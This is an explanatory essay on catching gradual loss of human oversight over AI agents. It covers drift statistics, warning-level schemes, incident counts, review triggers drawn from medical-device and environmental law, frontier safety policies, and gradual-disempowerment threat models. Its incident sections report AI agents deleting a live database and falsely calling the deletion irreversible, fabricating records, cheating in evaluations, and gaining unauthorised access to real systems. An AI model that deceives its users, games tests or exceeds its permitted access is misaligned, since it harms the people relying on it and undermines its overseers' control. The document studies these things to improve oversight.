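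The company can detect a rise sooner if it accepts more false alarms. Lowering the alarm level from 10 points to 8 would catch that two-point rise about two weeks sooner, but false alarms would come about every 340 weeks. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the shift the user wants to catch, so a k of 1 suits a rise of 2 points. SigmaXL relays advice from the statisticians William Woodall and Frederick Faltin to choose a larger k, so that shifts too small to matter don't set off the alarm.

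If each measure gives one false alarm every 930 weeks on average, a company that tracks forty separate measures will get one about every 23 weeks. If staff investigate several and find nothing, they may start to dismiss alarms, much as they click through permission prompts. These rates hold only if each week's variation is independent. False alarms will be more frequent if staff skip approvals for several weeks running, as they might at the end of the financial year.

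CUSUM is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the true starting share was 21% and the company recorded it as 20%, the alarm would go off after about 38 weeks on average, even though nothing had changed. A baseline averaged over 16 ordinary weeks would typically be off by about half a percentage point, and a newly installed agent has no such history to average.

After an alarm, the company has to decide whether to change the baseline. Factory engineers usually repair the machine and restart the chart with the same target. A company that finds nothing wrong at 24% may be tempted to make that the new baseline. If it does this every time, its fixed baseline becomes a rolling one, and it will get an alarm every eight weeks, each for a rise of 4 points, while the share climbs to 44% by week 48. Keeping the original 20% on the chart would at least show the total rise.

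### Averages that fall while every group rises

All these tests can fail if the company applies them to the wrong number. Suppose half its users are new and half are experienced, and they all run the same number of sessions. New users leave 20% of their sessions unsupervised and experienced users leave 40%. Over the next few months both groups become less careful, but the product also attracts many new users.

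| Users | Share of users, before | Unsupervised, before | Share of users, after | Unsupervised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 20% | 80% | 22% |
| Experienced | 50% | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| **All** | 100% | **30%** | 100% | **26.4%** |

Both groups supervise less than before, yet the average falls by 3.6 points. The change in the mix of users alone would lower it by 6 points, while the higher rates within both groups raise it by 2.4. A CUSUM chart of the overall average would stay at zero throughout. Claude Code's rapid growth in early 2026 could have had a similar effect on its average use of auto-approve.

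The company can correct for the mix by weighting the new rates by the old proportions. Half of 22% plus half of 44% is 33%, so supervision has fallen after all. The uncorrected figure can still be used to estimate how many sessions run unsupervised today, but it cannot show whether people are changing their habits.

Tracking a fixed cohort, such as everyone who joined in January, shows whether the same users hand over more over time. Suppose these users start at 20% and reach 40% by December. If people who join in December also start at 20%, the January users' experience is probably the reason for the rise, and the product and the general attitude towards it may not have changed. If the December newcomers start at 30%, something else has shifted too, perhaps a default setting.

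A cohort's average can also change because members leave. Suppose half of the January users run 10% of their sessions unsupervised and the other half run 50%, so the cohort's average is 30%. If the first half all cancel their subscriptions, the average rises to 50% even though nobody's habits changed. Comparing only users who stayed for the whole period avoids this, but the result then describes only those users.

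Averages can also hide growth at the extremes. If 990 of an agent's 1,000 weekly sessions last one minute and the other ten grow from half an hour to an hour each, the median stays at one minute and the mean rises by only 18 seconds. Yet those ten may be the sessions where the agent has the widest permissions and the most time to do damage. Claude Code's longest turns grew in much the same way.

Extremes are noisy because they involve few cases. In 1,000 sessions, only one lies above the 99.9th percentile, so that percentile can swing widely by chance. Counting the sessions that exceed a fixed length is usually steadier. If a company normally sees ten sessions a week longer than 20 minutes, chance alone will often produce 13, but it will produce 20 or more only about once in 290 weeks.

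### Warning levels for loss of control

Some worrying changes, such as models becoming more inclined to hide what they do, have no agreed metric. In their February 2026 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose tracking such changes with a method that US intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts list behaviours to watch for, called indicators, and then look for documented cases of them, called indications.

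The scheme has seven indicators: scheming (pursuing a goal covertly while appearing to cooperate), deception, manipulation, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and model and behaviour drift. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing the wrong goal. For example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the end.

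Six warning levels summarise how far the indications have gone.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
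| 4 | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, and harm at scale |

A scheme like this is useful only if different people looking at the same facts choose the same level. The report's leading example, the Replit agent that deleted a live database, is hard to classify. According to the report, the agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated, which suggests level 2, but they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming). Two indicators are enough for level 3. Three in a single case is one of the criteria for level 4, and concealment and measurable harm are others.

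Whether the world has reached level 4 depends on whether a level requires all its criteria or only one. The full table joins many of them with "and/or", which allows both readings. If level 4 requires everything in its row, one deleted database doesn't qualify, because the incidents must also be widespread. If any one criterion is enough, the world reached level 4 in 2025. The criteria also use words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" without defining them numerically. They set no period after which an old incident stops counting, so the level can rise as cases accumulate but has no clear way to fall.

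It can also be hard to decide whether a case counts. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol emptied the users table of a software engineer's live database after he asked it for sample data for local testing, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The agent had run the project's tests, and the address for the test database pointed to the live one. This looks like an ordinary accident that fits none of the seven indicators. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify insecure code from AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation, because the assistant completes the code without achieving what the user wanted. By that standard, a deletion during routine testing might count too.

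Level 1 depends on the line between evaluations and real use, which has also become less clear since the report appeared. Mint describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents in tests at the UK AI Security Institute sent malicious files to real people. The institute had given them internet access and deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. A strict reader would place both cases at level 1 because they began as tests, even though they affected outsiders.

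Drift is the indicator closest to a slow trend, but the main evidence for it is weak. The report cites a 2023 study by Stanford and Berkeley researchers that compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. Comparing two dates can show that behaviour differed, but not whether it declined gradually or changed in a single update.

The scheme still has some value without precise levels. It gives officials and engineers a shared list of things to look for, and is meant to get them to agree on responses before an emergency. Britain's terrorism threat levels, on which the scheme is partly modelled, also rest on judgement. However, one official body makes that judgement for the whole country, whereas any company or agency could apply the scheme's levels and reach its own answer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to name the current level.

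Testing whether raters agree is not difficult. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) had two experts score 52 social media posts from 0 to 9 for how strongly each showed an AI system scheming or doing something similar. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts reached 0.70, which is good but still reflects some disagreement. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report no such test of their levels. They could give twenty written cases to several analysts, then add numbers and time limits to the definitions of the levels wherever the answers differed.

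### Counting incidents

Counting incidents avoids the argument about levels, but the count depends heavily on who reports what. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came from companies that wished to remain anonymous.

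Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This may reflect Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. If a second company began publishing equally detailed reports, the count could jump without any change in how agents behave. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies never caught or didn't disclose.

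METR found no case where an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases on its list. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear on that list.

Incidents can also come to light late. Mint reports that Anthropic's review in September 2026 turned up a fourth case of unauthorised access, from January. Before that review, any comparison of January with later months would have used a January count that was too low. Counts for the most recent months are usually the least complete, which can make a rising trend look flat. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause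 investigations*. Such tracking would make counts from different months easier to compare.

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, produces the closest thing to a monthly series. It searches X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving, has a language model score them on the same scale from 0 to 9, and counts each incident that scores at least 5. It found 65 incidents in the month to 12 November 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that appeared to be about such behaviour grew only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

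This does not show that models became more inclined to misbehave. Several widely used agents came out during those months, and more people were giving agents more work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these causes from changes in reporting. Of their 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counts. If the observatory switched to a slightly stricter scoring model, the total could fall to as few as 182 even if the incidents themselves were the same. Comparisons with a fixed baseline therefore also require the method of measurement to stay the same.

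In August 2026, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the observatory's July count was nearly double June's. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the counts as 306 for July and 158 for June, and its headline gives a total of 1,664 for the year so far. If that total runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each. July would then be about a quarter above that average and roughly level with the month to 12 March, and much of the apparent surge would come from an unusually quiet June. The comparison assumes that the observatory had not changed its method since the spring.

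These swings are also much larger than chance would produce if people reported incidents independently. With an average of 240 a month, random variation would keep most months between about 210 and 270. A popular new agent or one widely shared story can prompt many people to post at once. Anyone setting an alarm for this series would have to estimate its usual variation from past months, of which there are few so far.

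The most serious gap is the missing denominator, the number of sessions in which an incident could have happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warned that growing use of unreliable agents could itself lead to more incidents. If agents improve from 10 incidents per million sessions to 8 per million while use grows from one million sessions to five million, incidents rise from 10 to 40 even though each session is safer. An official preparing for accidents needs that total, but deciding whether to trust an agent with a task requires the rate.

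Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) points out that somebody must notice an incident, recognise it as important and post it on X before the observatory can count it. Most people who post these incidents are software developers. If an office clerk's agent quietly exceeds its instructions, the incident is unlikely to be counted, so the figures probably understate the total and may miss growth outside programming.

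Controlled tests can give a rate because the total number of runs is known. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, 10 of 122 runs (8%) contained actions outside the intended scope, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The institute could repeat the same tests on later models and compare the rates. But 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions came from Mythos 5, so adding or removing one model could change the overall rate a great deal. The safeguards were also off, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

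### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have another way to anticipate trouble in systems that can change suddenly from one state to another. A clear lake may absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then turn murky with algae. Phosphorus already in the lake then keeps it murky even if the farms use much less fertiliser.

As such a system approaches its tipping point, the processes that normally restore it grow weaker, and it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This is critical slowing down. A simple model shows how to detect it. Let x(t) be the lake's distance from its normal state in week t:

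x(t) = a × x(t−1) + noise

The number *a* is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after a week. A disturbance halves in one week when *a* is 0.5, but takes between six and seven weeks to halve when *a* is 0.9. Successive measurements also become more alike as *a* rises, because each carries over more of the one before. The variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − *a*², so it is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5, although the disturbances are no bigger. Researchers can therefore look for slower recovery, greater similarity from week to week and wider swings, even while the average hardly moves.

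In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake in Michigan until small fish no longer dominated its food web. They compared the lake with a neighbouring one that they left alone, and found warning signs that appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The method works only under conditions that many systems do not meet. Something must pull the system back to normal after a disturbance, and that pull must weaken gradually. A large shock can push a system over without its recovery slowing first. Researchers also need frequent, consistent measurements over a long period. Wider swings alone are weak evidence, because the disturbances may have become larger.

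Permissions for AI agents mostly don't meet the first condition. When an office lets its agent email suppliers, no force pulls the permission back to where it was. A software company could also deliberately change a default on any day, without warning signs in the data. The monthly count of incidents on X covers too short a period and depends too much on publicity for this kind of analysis.

When people review an agent's work, backlogs that take longer and longer to clear may give a manager warning before the reviewers are overwhelmed. Suppose a team can check 100 changes a day and the agent makes 80. If an unusually busy day leaves 100 extra changes waiting, the team clears them in five days. When the agent makes 95 a day, the same backlog takes 20 days to clear, and at 100 a day it never clears.

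Nobody seems to have tested recovery time as a signal in the oversight of AI agents. A manager who knows how much the team can check could compare that with the workload instead. Recovery time would be more useful where the team's capacity is unknown, but even then it would mislead if tired reviewers cleared the backlog by skimming, because the team would appear to recover quickly.

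## Rules that trigger review by accumulated change

An alarm on a chart is useful only if someone has to respond to it. Organisations usually set a rule for this, for example that a manager must approve every new permission or that testers must examine every new model. People can follow such a rule every time without anyone examining the accumulated change. In the accounts office, the manager reviewed each of the six grants, but no rule required anyone to review all six together.

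### Four ways to bring the total into view

The office could keep the first-day list of permissions as a fixed reference point and show it beside each new request. It could set a cumulative trigger that requires a full review once the changes since the last review add up to a stated amount. It could hold reviews on set dates, whatever has changed. Or it could let permissions expire unless someone renews them.

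| Rule | Effect in the accounts office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference point | In week 6, the manager sees the payment request beside a first-day list with nothing on it | The manager can look at the list and approve anyway |
| Cumulative trigger, after every three grants | Full reviews in weeks 3 and 6 | A count treats opening a folder and paying an invoice alike |
| Periodic review, every three months | Full review in week 13, seven weeks after the last grant | Harm can happen before the date arrives |
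| Expiry after four weeks | Access to files lapses in week 5 and access to the mailbox in week 6 | Renewals can become one more prompt to click through |

The office could improve the cumulative trigger by assigning points to each new permission. It might give one point for reading something, two for changing records or writing to colleagues, and four for anything that reaches outsiders or spends money. If a review were due at six points, it would come in week four, just before the agent gained the right to email suppliers. Points still miss dangerous combinations, so the office would also need a rule for those, such as a full review of any grant that completes Willison's trifecta.

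The count of changes normally returns to zero after each review. If reviewers then compare the system only with the state they last approved, the baseline still moves, though less often and in larger steps, and they can miss how much has changed since the start. The office can avoid this by restarting the count but keeping in the review papers a list of what the system could do and was allowed to do on its first day.

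Expiry is the only one of the four rules under which permissions shrink if everyone forgets about them. However, the agent may stop halfway through the month-end accounts because the manager is on holiday when a permission lapses. If forty permissions each last four weeks from the day they are granted, the manager gets about ten renewal prompts a week, and experience with coding agents suggests that many people would soon approve them unread. If all forty lapse on the same day, the manager has to decide about the whole set.

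### Medical devices cleared by comparison

American medical-device regulation shows how change can accumulate over decades when each new product only has to resemble an earlier one. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The manufacturer rarely has to run clinical trials. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and that one by comparison with another.

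*Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example. In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tests samples for illegal drugs. Ten years later it cleared software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders as equivalent to that system, and in 2008 it cleared a test for finding where a tumour originated as equivalent to the software. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but evidence that one system can recognise an illegal drug does not show that another can identify a cancer.

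Zargar and Carr (2018) traced much longer chains in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*. Surgical mesh is netting that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. The researchers took all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, looked up the predicates their makers had cited, and repeated this for each predicate as far back as the records allowed. Predicates were on record for 74 of the 77. A typical mesh cited only one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. The chains for 52 of the 74 went back to meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe or effective. The other chains ended at missing records.

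Twelve of the 74 meshes descended from earlier ones that their makers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them. A new mesh does not necessarily have the old flaw, since a later designer may have corrected it. Zargar and Carr did not measure how often flaws carry over.

Comparing the new meshes directly with their oldest ancestor would have shown how far the designs had moved, but not whether the new meshes were safe, because nobody had properly tested the old ones. Similarly, a list of an AI agent's first-day permissions is a good reference point for measuring change, but someone still has to judge whether those permissions were sensible.

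Researchers call this kind of drift predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, whose maker justified three features by comparing them with different predicates. Each feature had a record of use, but nobody ran a clinical trial of the three together. The implant shed particles inside patients, and the company had to recall it. The features needed to be reviewed together, as an agent's permissions do.

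Comparing the designs of dozens of devices is slow, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose a shortcut. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, and a change of code along a chain suggests a new use or technology. They tried this on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 different devices under 15 codes in its ancestry, including an operating table. The code changes identify the links that deserve a closer look, though they don't show that the robot is unsafe. An office could similarly sort permissions into a few categories, such as reading, writing and spending, and review the whole set whenever its agent enters a new one.

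The FDA has partly dealt with the problem for changes to a single product. In a 2016 draft, it recommended that manufacturers compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version and consider the cumulative effect of the changes, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *When It's Time to Change, You've Got to Rearrange* (2016). The agency issued its final guidance in October 2017. Because the baseline stays fixed between clearances, ten small changes can together require a new application. Each new clearance resets the baseline, however, so the comparison limits drift within one generation of a device but not across successive generations.

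Makers of medical devices that use AI may want to update them often. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes how the agency allows for this with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended updates in advance, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each. Other changes can still require one. This is a staged rollout with a stated end point, and reviewers can consider all the updates together before the first one happens. But if they misjudge the plan, no later application will prompt them to look at those updates again.

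### Split projects in European environmental law

A 1985 European directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. For some types of project, states could set a threshold below which no assessment was needed. Ireland set its thresholds at 50 hectares for extracting peat, 70 for planting new forest and 100 for converting land to another use. The European Commission took Ireland to court, partly because a developer could avoid assessment by splitting a large project into small ones.

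The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in *Commission v Ireland* describes how land could be lost to projects that fell below the size thresholds for assessment. At Clonfinane bog, peat extraction began in 1994 without an assessment because it covered less than 50 hectares. By the time anyone asked whether it needed one, in 1996, it already covered more than that. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey counted 59 newly cleared sites totalling 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Farmers and contractors had levelled the limestone with bulldozers and sown pasture, and no authority had assessed any of the work.

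Ireland's forestry rule already contained a cumulative trigger, which added new planting to any adjoining land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The court pointed out that different developers could still plant next to one another if each stayed within 70 hectares. The three-year limit left another gap, because an applicant who planted 17 hectares every year would never have more than 68 counted but would have planted 340 after twenty years.

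Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. It added that the clearances in the Burren covered less than 1% of the area, and that an assessment could cost more than a small plot of peat was worth to the farmer who cut it for fuel. The court did not require proof of abuse and held that a law's wording can be defective before the law causes any harm. A state could exempt projects by size only if all the exempt projects, viewed as a whole, were unlikely to have significant effects. Ireland had not ensured this, so it lost on forestry, land conversion and peat.

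An office that lets staff grant AI agents minor permissions without a review can apply the court's test by asking whether it would accept an agent that held every permission the rule counts as minor. Ireland's point about the burden of review applies too, because a full review of every folder an agent opens would waste more time than it saved. As a compromise, the court suggested setting different thresholds for different kinds of project and place. An office could likewise set a low threshold for agents that handle payroll and a higher one for agents that book meeting rooms.

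One of the Commission's complaints was that rapid growth in sheep farming had degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The complaint failed because the Commission could not show that grazing sheep in this way was a "project" under the directive. A rule triggered by new permissions can likewise miss growth in an existing activity. If the accounts office sends its agent ten times as many invoices under the permission it already has, the risk grows without triggering a review.

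### Anthropic's trigger and its replacement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments about catastrophic risks from its models. From October 2024, it called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made once initial training was over. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with gains in efficiency, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

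If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth model after a full assessment has about 5.1 times the effective compute of the assessed model, which triggers a new assessment. The six-month clause covered improvements that would not show up in compute alone, such as those from extra training on particular tasks.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which relies on regular reports (Anthropic, 2026). Under version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), in force from 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. This periodic review must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

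Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed.

These comparisons can still detect change that accumulates in small steps. If several slightly better models go unanalysed, the gap to the last analysed model grows until the company has to call it significant. However, an analysis in a system card also counts, so if every release comes with one, the comparison point moves forward each time and only the Risk Report covers the whole change. The company also judges what "significantly" means, whereas the old policy gave a number.

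One threshold in the current policy uses a fixed baseline. Its conditions include AI doubling the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is based on a slightly different comparison, but its margin of error includes a doubling, so a measurement this imprecise could not show whether the company had reached the threshold.

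Dario Amodei announced a different kind of rule in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. This delays a permission that can itself make capabilities grow faster. The delay's effect will depend on what staff check during the two weeks.

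The 14-day wait applies to each model separately, however much models have changed since the last full review, so it does not measure accumulated change. It is also shorter than the 30 days the policy allows for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model. Unless Anthropic publishes before the deadline, the model could be helping to develop its successor before outsiders can read about its risks.

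### The EU's trigger points

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) focuses more on changes around a model, such as the tools it can use. The code is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models one way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

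Signatories carry out quick tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code's text, lists several ways to define these points: time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computation a model uses when it runs, and its affordances. A company could therefore retest a model whenever the model gains access to a new kind of tool, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

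The company must carry out a full review when something materially undermines its written case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, additional tools, wider use in other systems and serious incidents. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the review before it offers the new version. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where nothing has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

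The written case stays the same between reviews, so it provides a fixed reference point against which small changes can add up. One weakness is that "materially" has no numerical threshold, so a company that considers each new tool separately might find that none of them is material. Anthropic's switch of Claude Code to auto mode in August 2026 would be a hard case, because the code lists the degree of human oversight as a source of risk, but the switch changed a product's settings, not the model. The code doesn't cover the accounts office's six grants, because it applies to companies that provide models and not to their customers.

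The code also permits a comparison that resembles 510(k). A company can skip some requirements, including outside testing, if a model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full review, which should prevent long chains of exempt models. If the reference model stops qualifying as safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Meshes descended from recalled ones do not seem to have faced a comparable requirement.

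The code makes an exception for models already on the market when it was published in July 2025. These can serve as references without a full review, unless the company has reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. Meshes sold before 1976 could serve as predicates in much the same way. A new model must also score no higher than its reference on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from minor differences. The exception is therefore of little use for a new flagship model, though it could cover many smaller ones.

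### Reviewing the deployment

Developers know their models well but often don't know what customers will connect them to. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues focus on what models are connected to. They think researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. But people can already examine and limit three things outside the model.

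| | Questions for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| **Deployment context** | Is the setting high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research? Could a failure spread to connected systems? |
| **Affordances** | Does the task need this access? What else could the system do with it? |
| **Permissions** | Is this the least authority the task requires? Do the benefits of reduced oversight outweigh the risks? |

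Week two would have been the best time for the accounts office to ask what else the agent could do. The agent needed to read invoices, but access to the whole mailbox also exposed it to anything a stranger sent. The office could instead have given it a folder of invoices that staff had already checked.

Giving a system only the authority each task requires, known as the principle of least privilege, does not by itself limit the system's total authority. Each of the six grants might have been the minimum for its task, but the office kept adding tasks. The review of deployment context can help because it covers the whole arrangement. Stix and colleagues also advise planning for future systems that might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. A user who has a list of everything the system can already do would be better able to refuse.

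They expect economic and strategic pressure to push people to give AI more important work and wider access. Unless this is managed carefully, they think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability that a malfunction could cause loss of control. A hundred firms could each review their own agents properly without noticing that state approaching, just as neighbouring Irish developers could each stay within 70 hectares. Spotting it would require adding up access across firms, which none of these rules makes anyone responsible for doing.

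### Whether the rules loosened by steps

Companies can change the review triggers they set for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve AI companies. All twelve provided for updates, while nine specified when or how often to test models and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy, the oldest, dates from September 2023 and had gone through eight revisions by July 2026. The table gives the main changes.

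| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessment after six months of improvements instead of three; no fixed safety margin below thresholds | New reports on models' capabilities and safeguards |
| March 2025 | No promise to design tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | The main security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
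| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Regular public Risk Reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | None | A trust that helps to oversee the company can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| July 2026 | Complete reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance | The company must disclose when it removes material from public reports |

Several of the individual changes that loosened the policy are small. The interval between reviews, for example, was three months in the 2023 policy and is now three to six months. The promise to pause has changed most, and nearly all of that change came in a single, publicly announced revision. The expansion was therefore gradual in some details, but the most important change was not.

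The October 2024 revision looks more like normalisation of deviance, because Anthropic relaxed two requirements after missing them. It disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy allowed six months. It also disclosed that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin, and the new policy dropped the fixed margin.

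The company's reasons are plausible. Frequent deadlines had left staff less time to improve the tests, and existing methods could not measure the margin with confidence. Three days is also a trivial delay. But the record includes no limit on further relaxation, such as an advance statement of what evidence would make the company shorten the interval again.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises a delay only in certain circumstances. One is that it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had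 a significant lead.

Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for this situation. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

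Both sides want outside rules. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. The two sides disagree about what a company should do until that happens. Anthropic's case rests on a prediction, since it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It also withdrew the promise before a real pause could show which side was right. But a promise the company no longer expected to keep would have given the public false reassurance.

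The change may also affect how hard a company works on safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop these policies, says one original goal was to make developers treat safeguards as urgent, because they could not safely train a stronger model without them. To create that urgency, Anthropic now relies on public goals that it grades itself against and says are not hard commitments. Missing one would be embarrassing but would not stop a training run.

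Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. This difficulty is a fair argument for regular reports, because a threshold nobody can measure is a poor trigger. But the timing invites suspicion, because an outsider would most have wanted the promise to pause to remain in force when it was becoming harder to tell whether the threshold had been reached.

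Published comparisons mostly show how each version of a safety framework differs from the one before it. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its policy, and the EU code requires a changelog with every update to a signatory's framework. The code also requires signatories to assess, at least every twelve months, whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Regulators could ask for a comparison of the current framework with the first version as part of that assessment. Anyone can already make that comparison for Anthropic's policy because the company keeps its old versions online.

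## Whether small steps lead to catastrophe or guard against it

The accounts office could do without most review rules because it can usually take back a permission, but a society that hands much of its work and decision-making to AI systems might not be able to take them back. Some researchers argue that such a society could lose control of its future even if no AI system seized power and nobody decided to give up control. Others think small steps are the best protection against that outcome, because people can learn from each one.

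The argument for danger rests on four claims:

1. People keep handing work and decisions to AI systems because each step pays for whoever takes it.
2. People's influence over companies and governments depends partly on those institutions needing them.
3. The longer an institution relies on AI, the more it costs to go back.
4. No single event forces people to decide about the change as a whole.

If all four claims are true, people could lose control without anyone choosing it. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance and treats them as independent should put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. That may be too low, because the claims support one another. For instance, rapid adoption would also make people less needed and reversal harder.

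### Three versions of the argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they depended on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions lose a reason to serve them.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. In an example set in 2040, years of disinformation, surveillance and job losses have left countries fragile. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

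*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, stresses how hard it would be to reverse reliance on AI. It describes an economy too dependent on AI to switch it off.

| | What people lose gradually | Final shock needed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | No | Permanent loss of power, possibly extinction |
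| Kasirzadeh | Society's ability to recover from shocks | Yes | Irreversible collapse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Skills, and the practical ability to switch AI off | No | AI systems in effective control |

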